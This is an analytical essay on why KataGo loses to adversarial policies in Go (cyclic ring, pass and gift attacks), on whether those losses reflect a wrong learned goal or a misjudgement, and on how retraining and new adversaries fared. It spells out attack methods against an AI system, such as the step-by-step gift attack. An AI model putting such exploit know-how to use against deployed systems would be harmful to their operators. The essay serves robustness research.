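Results from later training don't fit a single miscount very well. Tseng and colleagues found that networks which had learned to resist one form of the cyclic attack still lost to others, in which the ring differed in size, location or the group of stones it enclosed. People found these variants about equally easy to handle. If every loss came from the same faulty count, a network that had learned to count correctly should have resisted all of them. Training may instead have taught the networks to recognise the particular rings they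 had trained against, and left the faulty method in place for the rest.

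## The view that behaviour cannot settle what the program is aiming at

The wrong-goal view and the misjudgement view may be two descriptions of the same program. If so, no record of KataGo's moves could show which is right. The arguments for this come mostly from research on inferring people's preferences and the philosophy of mind, so they need some adjustment before they apply to a Go program.

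### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could work out what people want by watching them. People make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to infer both what a person wants and how well the person pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann represent the goal by a reward function $R$, which gives a number to each action in each situation. A planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, a rule that picks one action for every situation. All of the person's biases and false beliefs belong to the planner. A pair fits the observed policy $\dot\pi$ if

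$$p(R)=\dot\pi$$

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal.

Most of these pairs are absurd, and one might hope to exclude them by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. By this measure, three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits:

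- The planner always returns the observed policy, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the observed policy does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the observed policy does and 0 for anything else.

Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so every pair that fits must contain enough information to generate it. These three pairs add only a few lines of code to a description of the policy, so no other pair can be much simpler than these.

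Preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour doesn't separate a goal from its opposite either. An agent that wants $R$ and plans well behaves exactly like one that wants $-R$ but plans as if it wanted the opposite. Reversing both the goal and the planning adds little more than two minus signs to the explanation.

The weakest step is the claim that the pair that people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture. They argue that an exact description of human biases needs a lot of information, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument applies poorly to KataGo, because anyone can read the code for its search and utility, and only its network is opaque.

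Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation can't supply them. For KataGo, the natural assumption is that a program trained to win is trying to win. That may well be reasonable, but the wrong-goal view disputes it.

### Two programs that play the same losing moves

Let $\hat w(s,a)$ be an estimate of the chance that move $a$ wins in position $s$, including any error about rings. One program wants to win and trusts this estimate. A second program has no interest in winning. It receives a reward after each of its moves, and the reward is $\hat w(s,a)$ itself. Both choose

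$$\arg\max_a \hat w(s,a)$$

The first program has the right goal but miscounts rings. The second plans perfectly, but its goal is to reach positions that look won under the same miscount. Both leave the same rings undefended on the same turns in every game.

A value estimate hides the difference because it combines belief and aim in one number. Suppose the game depends on whether a ring survives, and a program values the position at

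$$V=q\,u_{\text{alive}}+(1-q)\,u_{\text{dead}}$$

where $q$ is the chance it gives the ring, and the two $u$ terms are how much it values each outcome. A program that cares only about winning has $u_{\text{alive}}=1$ and $u_{\text{dead}}=-1$. If it wrongly gives the ring a 90% chance, then $V=0.9-0.1=0.8$. Another program might correctly give the ring a 10% chance but hardly mind losing it, with $u_{\text{dead}}=0.78$. Its value is $0.1+0.9\times0.78$, which is also about 0.8. Only the products enter the sum, so a change in what the program values can offset almost any mistake about the odds.

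Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a similar mixture in reward functions. These often combine what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else, and people can be wrong about the means. A program's high rating for large connected groups could likewise reflect a goal of having them or an estimate that they help win games.

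Even an observer who knew a program's goal could not always work out its beliefs from its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical program that chooses between two treatments and knows that the first helps 40% of ordinary patients and the second 60%. Doctors then want to use the program on patients whose blood pressure a second drug has changed. One model of the disease implies that the treatments would help 20% and 80% of these patients, and another implies 80% and 40%. Both models fit everything seen in ordinary patients exactly, so nobody can tell from the program's past choices which treatment it would now prefer.

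Past behaviour still narrows the possibilities. The second treatment's advantage in the new patients could lie between −1 and 1 before any observations, and the data narrow this to between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues prove that such data can sometimes rule out a decision if the program is competent and chooses what it expects to be best. Ruling one out is more likely when the new situation was already common in the data. Large rings are rare in ordinary Go, so ordinary games provide very little evidence of how a program judges them.

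### Networks without an overall goal

Everything so far assumes that the program has a goal. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues for treating reward as a signal that changes a network rather than as a goal the network learns. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever led to the reward, such as a rule for grabbing rubbish in the middle of the robot's view. They don't strengthen plans to get the button pressed unless the robot already acts on such plans.

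Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek it, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. The learned-optimisation argument relies on the same point, but Turner also doubts that a reward expresses a goal in the first place.

Turner later limited the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards, without using a model of the world to plan. A forum post, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, cites an objection from the writer gwern that a broad range of other learning algorithms do optimise for reward. KataGo's search clearly plans with a model, so Turner's argument applies at most to its network. Training strengthens whatever in the network helps to predict the search's moves and the results of games.

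The network might then consist of many local rules. One rule might extend a stone with one liberty left, another might join two groups that the opponent could separate, and a third might play elsewhere when a group looks safe. Together, these rules would win nearly all ordinary games. But the third rule would fail against the cyclic attack, because it would apply to a ring that looks safe but isn't, and the ring would die. Saying that such a network wanted the wrong thing would be misleading, and saying that it held a false belief would not be much better.

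In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) cite an experiment in which activity in the brains of mice tracked progress through a task, and infer that an animal can reach a goal without representing it. This gives some support to the idea that KataGo follows a long list of rules without representing a goal, but for KataGo that is only a possibility. Any policy can be written as such a list, so KataGo's moves can't show that its network contains nothing else.

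### Goals as good predictions

Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that a goal need not be a separate item inside a system. One can predict a system from its physical make-up, from what its designers built it to do, or from the beliefs and desires that a rational agent in its place ought to have. Dennett calls the last method the intentional stance, and he holds that a system has beliefs and desires if the stance reliably predicts what it does. For instance, one can use the stance to predict that a chess computer won't take a knight if doing so would lead to the loss of a rook. Most positions offer many legal moves but only about half a dozen sensible ones, so the stance is useful even when it can't predict the exact move.

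By that standard a lectern might seem to have desires, because we can predict that it will stay put by supposing that it wants to. Dennett replies that supposing this adds nothing, since everyone already knew the lectern would not move. His reply also works against the first of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs, and against a reward for doing whatever the policy does. It doesn't rule out the program with the strange goal, because $\hat w$ does predict that program's moves, equally well on either description.

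Dennett accepts that two interpretations of a system's behaviour can be about equally good and better than any others, in which case there may be no further fact about which is correct. He thinks this hardly matters for people, because few interpretations fit a system with many ways of sensing and acting. Many interpretations fit a simple thermostat, which could also control the water level in a tank. KataGo is in some ways closer to the thermostat, since it can only place a stone or pass.

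His rules for interpretation do slightly favour the misjudgement view. An interpreter who follows them assumes true beliefs and sensible desires, and needs a special explanation to attribute a false belief or a harmful desire. The liberty-counting hypothesis would explain a false belief about rings. Nobody has explained in comparable detail how KataGo might have come to want something that makes it lose the rings.

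### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a utility function $\mathcal U$ than by guessing at random:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{m}\in\Pi_{\mathcal U}}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi^{m}(D\mid \mathbf{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

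Here $D$ is a decision, $\mathbf{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the system makes it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The set $\Pi_{\mathcal U}$ contains the most random policy for each achievable level of success. This lets the measure detect imperfect pursuit of a goal without further assumptions about how the system behaves.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2=-0.50$. A random guess scores $\ln0.5=-0.69$. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

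A similar calculation is possible for a much simplified Go program. Suppose that it always chooses between one winning and one losing move. In ordinary positions it picks the winning move 95% of the time, but with a ring on the board it picks the losing move 95% of the time. The wrong-count goal favours the winning move in ordinary positions and the losing move when there is a ring. The scores then depend on which positions the test includes:

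| Share of test positions with a ring | MEG for winning | MEG for the wrong-count goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.492 | 0.495 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.495 |
| 100% | 0.495 | 0.495 |

When few positions contain rings, the measure barely distinguishes the goals. When half of them do, it gives the wrong-count goal a higher score, but this doesn't refute the misjudgement view. The measure is calculated from what each move would really achieve, so a false belief registers as either weak pursuit of a goal or pursuit of a different one. When every position has a ring, winning scores as high as the other goal even though the program nearly always loses. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that consistently doing badly at a goal counts as much as consistently doing well, and suggest giving the score a minus sign when performance is worse than random.

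They also warn that the choice of variables matters. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking the actions it takes, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's second absurd pair. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such scores describe how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it, not an objective property of the system. They ask, for example, how one could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning by a certain margin. One can answer the same question about KataGo's search by reading its code, but not about its network.

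Another measure is meant to distinguish an agent that lacks skill from one that isn't pursuing the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means random performance. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 on a tower-building task if it builds the best tower its measurements allow. Applying this measure to KataGo would mean testing first whether the program can recognise a ring in danger, and then whether it uses that ability during games.

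### How tests could narrow the split

In Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the observer already knows the program's whole policy, so watching it in more situations adds nothing. Researchers who study KataGo don't know its whole policy, and they can also change the program. Someone could still fit a new planner and goal to every result, but a description that has to be rewritten after each test predicts poorly. Four kinds of test seem useful.

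Changing the position can distinguish between particular rival explanations of what a program is aiming at. In the earlier example, both programs valued the position at 0.8. Once the ring has come off the board, the program that aims to win should value the position at −1, while the one that gives this loss little weight should still value it at 0.78. The bot that Pelrine beat in the nine-stone game resigned after losing its ring, which fits the first program much better.

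KataGo's ownership prediction is even more helpful because it is closer to a belief separate from any aim. If the network judged correctly that the ring would die but its goal gave that no weight, it should still predict the death. Wu's edited boards showed that KataGo wrongly predicts survival. This is good evidence against the explanation that the network judges rings correctly but values something else. A faulty concept of survival could still be part of both the network's beliefs and whatever goal it has.

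Adding search can test whether KataGo's goal depends only on the board immediately after its move. If it did, searching further ahead should not change its move, but longer searches corrected the move in most of the lost games that Wang and colleagues examined. This is evidence against that narrow version of the strange goal, at least for the complete program. But a program that applied the wrong count to positions many moves later would also change its move, because the ring would already be gone in those positions.

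Retraining on games with rings is harder to interpret, since new examples could correct a belief, a goal or a local rule. A more selective test would train only the ownership prediction on ring positions, not on the moves or results of those games. If KataGo then began to defend its rings, better information would appear to have been enough to correct its play. If it predicted the loss of a ring and still played elsewhere, that would count against the misjudgement view. However, the outputs share most of the network, so even this training might change more than KataGo's beliefs.

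The most direct test of what a program is aiming at would be to change a quantity inside its network while it evaluates a position. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a general reason to look beyond behaviour: a system with the wrong objective may behave well because good behaviour serves that objective. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals can be found inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and a separate classifier could not tell from the weights which task a network had learned. But the weights determine everything such a network does, so running it on a few examples would have revealed its task. Their result shows that networks with the same goal may not share a recognisable pattern in their weights, but an experiment on a single network doesn't need a shared pattern.

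In KataGo, researchers would have to find something that acts as a count of a ring's liberties, then set it to the correct number. If the ownership prediction, the value estimate and the suggested move all improved, a mistaken belief would be the natural explanation. If only the ownership prediction improved, the suggested move would have to depend on something else, perhaps a separate goal or one of many local rules.

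## How the program behaves while it is losing

Wang and colleagues recorded KataGo's predictions at each turn of its games against the cyclic-adversary. When KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning falls helps to distinguish a program that misjudges its position from one that predicts the loss but keeps playing for something other than winning.

### Confidence until just before the capture

Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of a game it goes on to lose. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring.

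To compare many games, they used a penalty called binary cross-entropy. If KataGo gives itself a chance $p$ of winning, the penalty is

$$\begin{cases}-\ln p & \text{if it goes on to win}\\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if it goes on to lose}\end{cases}$$

The penalty for a prediction of 50% is 0.69 whoever wins. For a prediction of 99%, it is only 0.01 if KataGo wins, but 4.6 if it loses. Wang and colleagues averaged the penalty over the course of games against the adversary, in which KataGo used 4,096 visits, and over games that KataGo played against itself. In the games that the adversary won, the penalty was higher than in self-play for most of the game, and came close to the self-play level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. This is compatible with KataGo's predicted chance of winning collapsing one move before the capture, because play often continues after the ring is captured.

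The estimate can also swing back and forth, as it did in a game that Wang and colleagues picked at random. At move 248, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 91%, according to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*. The estimate was below 1% at KataGo's next turn, move 250, and back above 99% by move 254. The swings happened during a ko. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident. It captured the ring at move 273.

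### What the late collapse can show

If KataGo's objective is to win but it misjudges the ring as safe, its estimated chance of winning should stay high while the capture is too far ahead for the search to find, and drop once the search finds it. This would also explain the swings, because each recapture in a ko can bring the capture of the ring closer or delay it. If KataGo's goal had instead changed at move 250, it would have had to change back by move 254.

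KataGo predicted a win while it made the moves that lost the game. This is good evidence against the idea that it judged the ring correctly but was pursuing a goal other than winning. Training pushes the value head to predict the result of the game, whatever the policy head has learned to pursue. If KataGo had judged the ring correctly, its estimate should therefore have fallen once it could no longer save the ring, and it should have predicted a loss while it continued to pursue the other goal.

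The late collapse is weaker evidence against the idea that the value head tracks something other than winning. If it tracked the size of KataGo's largest group, for example, its estimate would also stay high until the capture and then fall. Separating these explanations requires a game that KataGo wins despite losing the ring.

The one game Pelrine lost to the KataGo bot on KGS fits this description, according to FAR AI. In two of the games he won, the bot resigned after losing its ring. Go programs usually resign when their estimated chance of winning stays below some threshold, so the estimate presumably didn't stay that low in the game the bot won. This suggests that the estimate depends on the result and not just on the largest group. But this is only one game, and the bot's operator had customised the program.

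The network can also recognise a loss without search once the ring has been captured. In one game shown on *Adversarial policies in Go*, a later KataGo network that played without search finally predicted a 0% chance of winning and a loss by 103.1 points. It didn't rate the lost position as a success, though it had already trained on some ring positions, and a finished board is much easier to judge than one with a ring still under attack.

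The pass attack gives KataGo no time to change its estimate, because the game ends when KataGo passes and the adversary passes in reply. In the 250 games that Wang and colleagues examined, KataGo's value head gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning after its last move, but it won 1.2% of the games. Its predictions of the final score had a mean squared error of 49,742, or a typical error of about 223 points. The network's moves and predictions were wrong in the same way, because it passed in positions where it expected to win easily.

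### What happens with more search

If the search maximises the right thing and the network misjudges some positions, looking further ahead should lead to better play. The cyclic-adversary's win rate against unpatched KataGo does fall as KataGo searches more:

| KataGo's visits | Games the adversary won | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1% to 98.2% |
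| 1 million | 41 of 50 | 82% | 68.6% to 91.4% |
| 10 million | 36 of 50 | 72% | 57.5% to 83.8% |

These are Clopper-Pearson intervals, which contain every true win rate that is plausible given the observed result. The drop between 4,096 and one million visits is too large to be chance, but the drop between one million and ten million is only five games out of 50 and could easily be chance. Even at ten million visits, the lower end of the interval is above 50%.

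The visit counts somewhat overstate the difference in strength, because running a search on more parallel threads for the same number of visits tends to make a program weaker. To finish the games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues used 10 threads at a million visits and 1,024 at ten million. Ten million visits would still take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so this defense is impractical in ordinary use.

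The adversary's win rate could fall when KataGo searches more even if KataGo evaluates its rings no better. Wang and colleagues point out that the adversary simulates a KataGo that doesn't search, so its predictions get worse as the real KataGo searches more. The adversary also wasn't trained against such deep searches. And KataGo might build fewer rings when it searches more, without getting better at detecting when one is in danger.

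Pelrine's review of 50 games at a million visits suggests that the adversary lost some of them through its own mistakes. It lost nine games, but in five of those it had trapped a ring and could have forced a win, then let the ring escape. KataGo had therefore made a mistake that left it in a lost position in at least 46 of the 50 games, including the 41 that the adversary won.

Tests on fixed positions avoid these problems, because the adversary doesn't have to play. Longer searches corrected KataGo's errors in most of the ten lost positions that Wang and colleagues tried first. They then tested six positions in which the adversary's trap was only three moves long. KataGo chose the right move in none of them with 5,000 visits, two with 50,000, four with 250,000 and five with 500,000. In the remaining position, it failed with a million visits but succeeded with 2.5 million. A human who sees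 the danger doesn't need such a search, so KataGo's search was making up for a very poor first estimate.

Tseng and colleagues compared this improvement with the usual benefit of searching more. They had KataGo networks play copies of themselves, increasing the network's search while keeping the copy's fixed. Even networks that had trained against ring attacks needed more extra search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat their own copies. An adversary's win rate against one such network fell only from 75% to 56% when the network went from 4,096 to 65,536 visits. Search worked much better against some other attacks. One adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096.

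The pass attack is at the easy end of this range, since FAR AI found that even a little search stops it.

### Whether the improvement comes from the network

One could object that better play with more search is not evidence of what the network learned. Programmers wrote both the rule that scores finished games and the search that maximises that score. If the search reaches a finished game and avoids a loss, it is applying the programmers' objective.

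This objection is convincing for the pass attack, because a short search gets the true score from the code.

It is weaker for the cyclic attack. The game that Pelrine annotated lasted 109 moves after the one that decided whether the ring would be captured, and no search at that point could have played out most of the possible endings. A deep search can reach the capture of the ring, but the value head evaluates most of the positions that follow. The search avoids the losing move mainly because the value head rates those positions low. Better play therefore depends on the network having learned that KataGo is losing once the ring is gone.

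So the network's estimate matches the specified objective after the capture but not before. A mistake about whether the capture will happen explains this directly. A wrong goal could also explain it, but only if it favoured the wrong positions before the capture and the right ones afterwards. A goal of reaching positions that look won under a mistaken liberty count could do this, but it would have to include the same mistake as the first explanation.

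Without search, KataGo plays straight from its policy head, so neither the scoring code nor the search's utility affects its moves. It lost all 1,000 games played this way against the cyclic-adversary. This shows that the policy head's own moves leave rings undefended, so search doesn't introduce the error. It also means that the policy head and the value head make matching mistakes. In *CoinRun*, by contrast, the policy kept going right even where that took the agent past the point its critic valued most.

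The agreement between KataGo's policy and value heads is weak evidence that they share the aim of winning. The policy head learned by imitating searches that relied on the value head, so it would have picked up the value head's mistakes even if it had learned only a collection of rules for choosing moves.

### Whether KataGo is playing well for another end

If KataGo's losses are cases of goal misgeneralisation, its play must fit some goal other than winning. The obvious candidates are gaining territory, building a large score margin and keeping large groups alive.

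Tseng and colleagues describe a defence that makes all three look unlikely. In the cyclic attacks they illustrate, KataGo can save its ring by capturing the adversary's small group inside it. That group has few liberties and cannot defend itself, and they say an amateur would get this right virtually every time. The capture would keep KataGo's largest group alive, add to its territory, increase its margin and win the game. A program that judged the position correctly and pursued any of these goals should make the capture.

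The final scores also count against the idea that KataGo was playing for territory or margin. FAR AI lists six sample losses without search, by 106.5 to 137.5 points, and six at ten million visits, by 89.5 to 167.5 points. These samples are small, but they give no sign that KataGo was giving up the win to gain points. Deeper search also doesn't seem to make the loss smaller when the attack succeeds.

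KataGo's utility function rewards points as well as winning, which may help explain why it doesn't defend the ring just in case. Under the settings in Wu's paper, gaining two points more than expected adds about 0.027 to the utility. Removing a 1% risk of losing the ring adds about 0.024, even if losing the ring would mean losing the game and 200 points. So if the risk really were 1%, KataGo would do better to take the two points than to defend. Because the designers chose this utility, failing to defend against a small risk isn't evidence of a different learned goal.

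Games in which KataGo keeps connecting its stones until they are captured come closest to showing that it pursues a goal other than winning. In one game against an early version of the cyclic-adversary, KataGo could have given up some stones at the bottom of the board to save the main group. It connected them instead, which let the adversary capture everything on the right. *Iterated adversarial training* describes a similar game played by a retrained network. The adversary threatened to split the network's stones, and the network connected them at moves 218 and 220, using up liberties each time. It made a fatal mistake at move 222, and the adversary captured the whole group on the next move.

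These moves would serve the goal of connecting stones well, whether or not the stones survive, but would defeat the goal of keeping large groups alive. Connecting is also the natural choice for a player who is trying to win and believes the group has liberties to spare.

A position that Wang and colleagues built by hand is evidence that KataGo does not have a goal of connecting stones. Black has several separate columns of stones and can always win by joining them, then capturing a large white group. If White plays between two columns, Black only has to connect those two, and if White plays elsewhere, Black can connect any pair. When KataGo played both sides, it lost as Black 40% of the time. A network that competently pursued connection should do well here, because connecting is all it has to do at first. But the position is very unlike an ordinary game, so KataGo could fail at it for other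 reasons.

For the pass attack, a better candidate objective is winning by human scoring. A commenter in the forum thread *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* at first thought this was what KataGo does. It is the only candidate that KataGo achieves in the games it loses to this attack. But a network whose objective is to win under the computer's rules would pass in the same positions if it wrongly predicted that those rules ignore hopeless stones.

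One could test this by replacing the hopeless stones with groups that are clearly alive, so that passing loses under human scoring too. If the network still passed, it would not be playing for a win by human scoring, but if it stopped passing, both explanations would remain possible. One could then change the rules in the network's input. A network that aims to win under whatever rules apply, and has learned how they differ, should pass less often when hopeless stones count.

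Sometimes KataGo fails to win for a reason that has nothing to do with learning. *Iterated adversarial training* describes an adversary that passes in the first few moves. When KataGo plays White, it could pass too and win at once because of komi, but it plays on because a default setting forbids the pass. Turning the setting off defeats the adversary in these games. Someone who saw only the moves might conclude that KataGo had learned an objective other than winning.

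A useful experiment on the cyclic attack would compare KataGo's moves on pairs of boards. On one board, KataGo's group would form a closed ring that the adversary threatens to capture. On the other, one or two changed stones would leave the ring open, but the threat and the saving move would be the same. Each board would also offer a few points elsewhere. If KataGo aims to win and misjudges only closed rings, it should defend the open ring but take the points when the ring is closed. If it values the points more than the group, it should take them on both boards. Wu's edited boards show that KataGo predicts the fate of open and closed rings differently, but he looked mainly at its predictions. This experiment would test whether its moves differ in the same way.

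Researchers could test whether KataGo has learned to preserve large groups for their own sake by giving it positions without any ring, in which it must give up a large group to win by half a point. If it kept the group and lost, even though its value head correctly predicted that loss, that would be evidence of a goal other than winning. Its games against the adversary don't provide that evidence.

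## Whether further training removes the weakness

If KataGo loses its rings because ordinary games rarely contain them, training on more games with rings should help. KataGo's developers have done this since December 2022. Tseng and colleagues tested how well it had worked by training new adversaries against the improved networks. They also tried two defences of their own: nine rounds of training against successive adversaries, and a Go program built on a different type of network. Both kinds of extra training nearly eliminated losses to the original cyclic-adversary, but new adversaries beat all three defences.

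### What would count as a repair

A network can beat one adversary and lose to the next, so surviving the original attack is too easy a test. Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter test called human robustness. In this test, someone who can foresee the whole game lets a person of ordinary skill choose a few of the program's moves, without telling the person what is coming. The program fails if the person would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. The improvement must be intentional so that the test excludes beginners who save a group only because they defend everything.

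Another measure is the cost of an attack. For a program $\pi$ and a share of games $p$, it can be written as

$$C_p(\pi)=\min_{A}\{\,c(A) : A \text{ wins at least } 1-p \text{ of its games against } \pi\,\}$$

where $c(A)$ is the compute needed to train adversary $A$, which may not use more compute per move than $\pi$ does. Any successful adversary puts an upper limit on this cost, but a failed one doesn't put a lower limit on it. An attacker could always repeat the program's own training and win about half the games, so $C_{0.5}$ can't be more than the cost of training the program. For this reason, it is useful to give the adversary's compute as a share of the victim's:

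| Network | Adversary | Share of the network's compute | Win rate, 512 visits | Win rate, 4,096 visits | Win rate, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | – | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
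| After nine rounds | Last of the nine | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh cyclic | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

The visits are the network's. The adversaries always used 600, and their compute includes the training of any earlier adversary they started from.

### Starting games from ring positions

KataGo's developers hand-wrote positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way, and at first started 0.08% of self-play games from them. KataGo played both sides, so the network could learn from games in which one side captured a ring of stones. Go players online found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, and the developers added these, raising the share of games started this way to a few tenths of a per cent.

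The original attack soon stopped working. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games without search. The December 2023 network, which had about three times as much of this training, never lost to that adversary.

Wang and colleagues had already retrained their adversary against the May 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues trained it further, for the equivalent of 1,098 days on one V100 processor, regularly replacing its opponent with the latest KataGo network. The adversary then won 65% of games against the December 2023 network with 4,096 visits. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer ways to attack, so the adversary had to be more precise.

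In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this adversary's games to the training data. The adversary won only 3% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. But Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary that Wang and colleagues had retrained for another 293 days, and it then won 75% of games. This took less than 1% of the compute used to train the network. The new adversary attacked a larger, longer ring, and its win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

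This adversary also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network with 65,536 visits, more than the 27% won by the adversary trained to beat that network. KataGo was therefore already vulnerable to larger rings before its developers added the latest positions, which fixed its weakness to another kind of ring but not to these.

Pelrine again learned the attacks from game records. When he copied the first of these adversaries, he needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but with the larger ring he beat it at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. His games, described in FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training*, suggest that the network had learned something about rings. At move 142 of the game with the larger ring, it gave its ring an eye although it could still have gained points elsewhere. At move 232, it missed an attack on a neighbouring group that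 could have gained enough time to save the ring.

### The gift attack

Training on rings can only help with attacks that involve rings. To encourage a different strategy, Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary from an early version of the cyclic one, saved before it had begun to specialise in rings. The new adversary learned what they call the gift attack, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network playing with 512 visits. They estimate that this network is superhuman at 64 visits.

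The attack uses a small space inside one of the adversary's nearly dead groups, where KataGo already has one stone:

1. KataGo plays a second stone beside the first.
2. The adversary captures both stones by placing one of its own.
3. KataGo would like to capture that stone, but this would recreate the position from before step 1. The rule against repeating positions forbids it.
4. The adversary uses its next turn to secure a second eye, and the group is now alive.

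KataGo would gain nothing from the first step even without the rule. If it could recapture, the board would be back where it started with the adversary to move, as if KataGo had passed.

In the game that *Positional adversarial training* describes, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, but doing so again at move 344 let a large group survive that should have died. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost.

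Wu described the network's output in a comment on the forum post *Beyond the Board*. The predictions of the policy and value heads don't reflect the danger, although it is only two or three moves away. Their predictions for these positions also stay the same when the input specifies a different version of the repetition rule. KataGo can play under several versions, and the difference between them almost never matters. Similar shapes also occur in ordinary games, where the moves come in a different order and the gift does no harm. Wu's best guess was that the network had learned that the shape is harmless and had applied this too widely.

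This is better evidence of a mistaken belief than the lost games alone. If the network had judged the position correctly but gave no weight to losing the group, its prediction of the result should have depended on whether the rules allowed the recapture. The training on ring positions doesn't seem to have caused the error, because Wu found that older networks misjudge the positions too.

The gift attack was easier to stop than the cyclic attack. It became much less effective when KataGo used more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine could reproduce it only against KataGo with a single visit, and failed several times at 256 and 512 visits. After KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training data, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network with 512 visits. But Tseng and colleagues don't report retraining the adversary against that network, so it is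 unclear whether a variant would work.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers responded to attacks as people reported them, and only a small share of their training games contained rings. Tseng and colleagues tested whether a more systematic effort would do better. They took the 2022 network that Wang and colleagues had attacked, trained it further against the cyclic-adversary, then retrained the adversary against the improved network. They did nine rounds of this.

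In each round, the network played 18% of its games against the current adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. The final network kept most of that skill and was still clearly superhuman, although the original network won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits.

Early in each round, the network usually reached a win rate above 95% at 256 visits, and it still beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But it rarely reached 100%, and with very little search it still often lost. In the last round, its win rate stayed at around 97% with 300 visits, while at 8 visits it rose from 49% to only 74%. So the network on its own had not fully learned to resist even the attack it was training against, and search compensated for much of this weakness.

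All nine adversaries attacked rings of stones, but the details changed with each retraining. One adversary put a small living group inside the ring, the next put a very large group there, and later ones used kos inside the ring. The last adversary placed four stones in a diamond, which KataGo surrounded with a square. It won 42% of games against the final network at 65,536 visits, although it had trained only against the network at up to 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues did not train the network against this adversary.

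The last adversary also won 36% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, without any training against it. The same attack therefore worked on two networks that had learned to resist rings in different ways, one from hand-written positions and the other from games against adversaries. The networks shared much of their earlier training, so the attack may exploit a weakness that neither defence removed.

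A real attacker would not have access to the networks from the intermediate rounds. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a fresh adversary, starting from the same early version that had led to the gift attack. It again learned to attack rings, despite the network's training against them, and won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A second adversary, started from the finished cyclic-adversary, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

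These low win rates suggest that the nine rounds made attacks harder when the network searches more. But the fresh adversaries might have improved with more training, since the original adversary began to win consistently against searching victims only late in its training. The network was also still vulnerable to the last of the nine adversaries.

Nine rounds may have been too few. Training the adversaries took the equivalent of 5,114 V100 days, about 18 times the 282 spent on the network's defence, so finding new attacks limited the number of rounds. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, and suggest looking for ways to produce them with less compute. They also suggest methods that aim for an equilibrium, but they tested neither idea.

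### A vision transformer instead of a convolutional network

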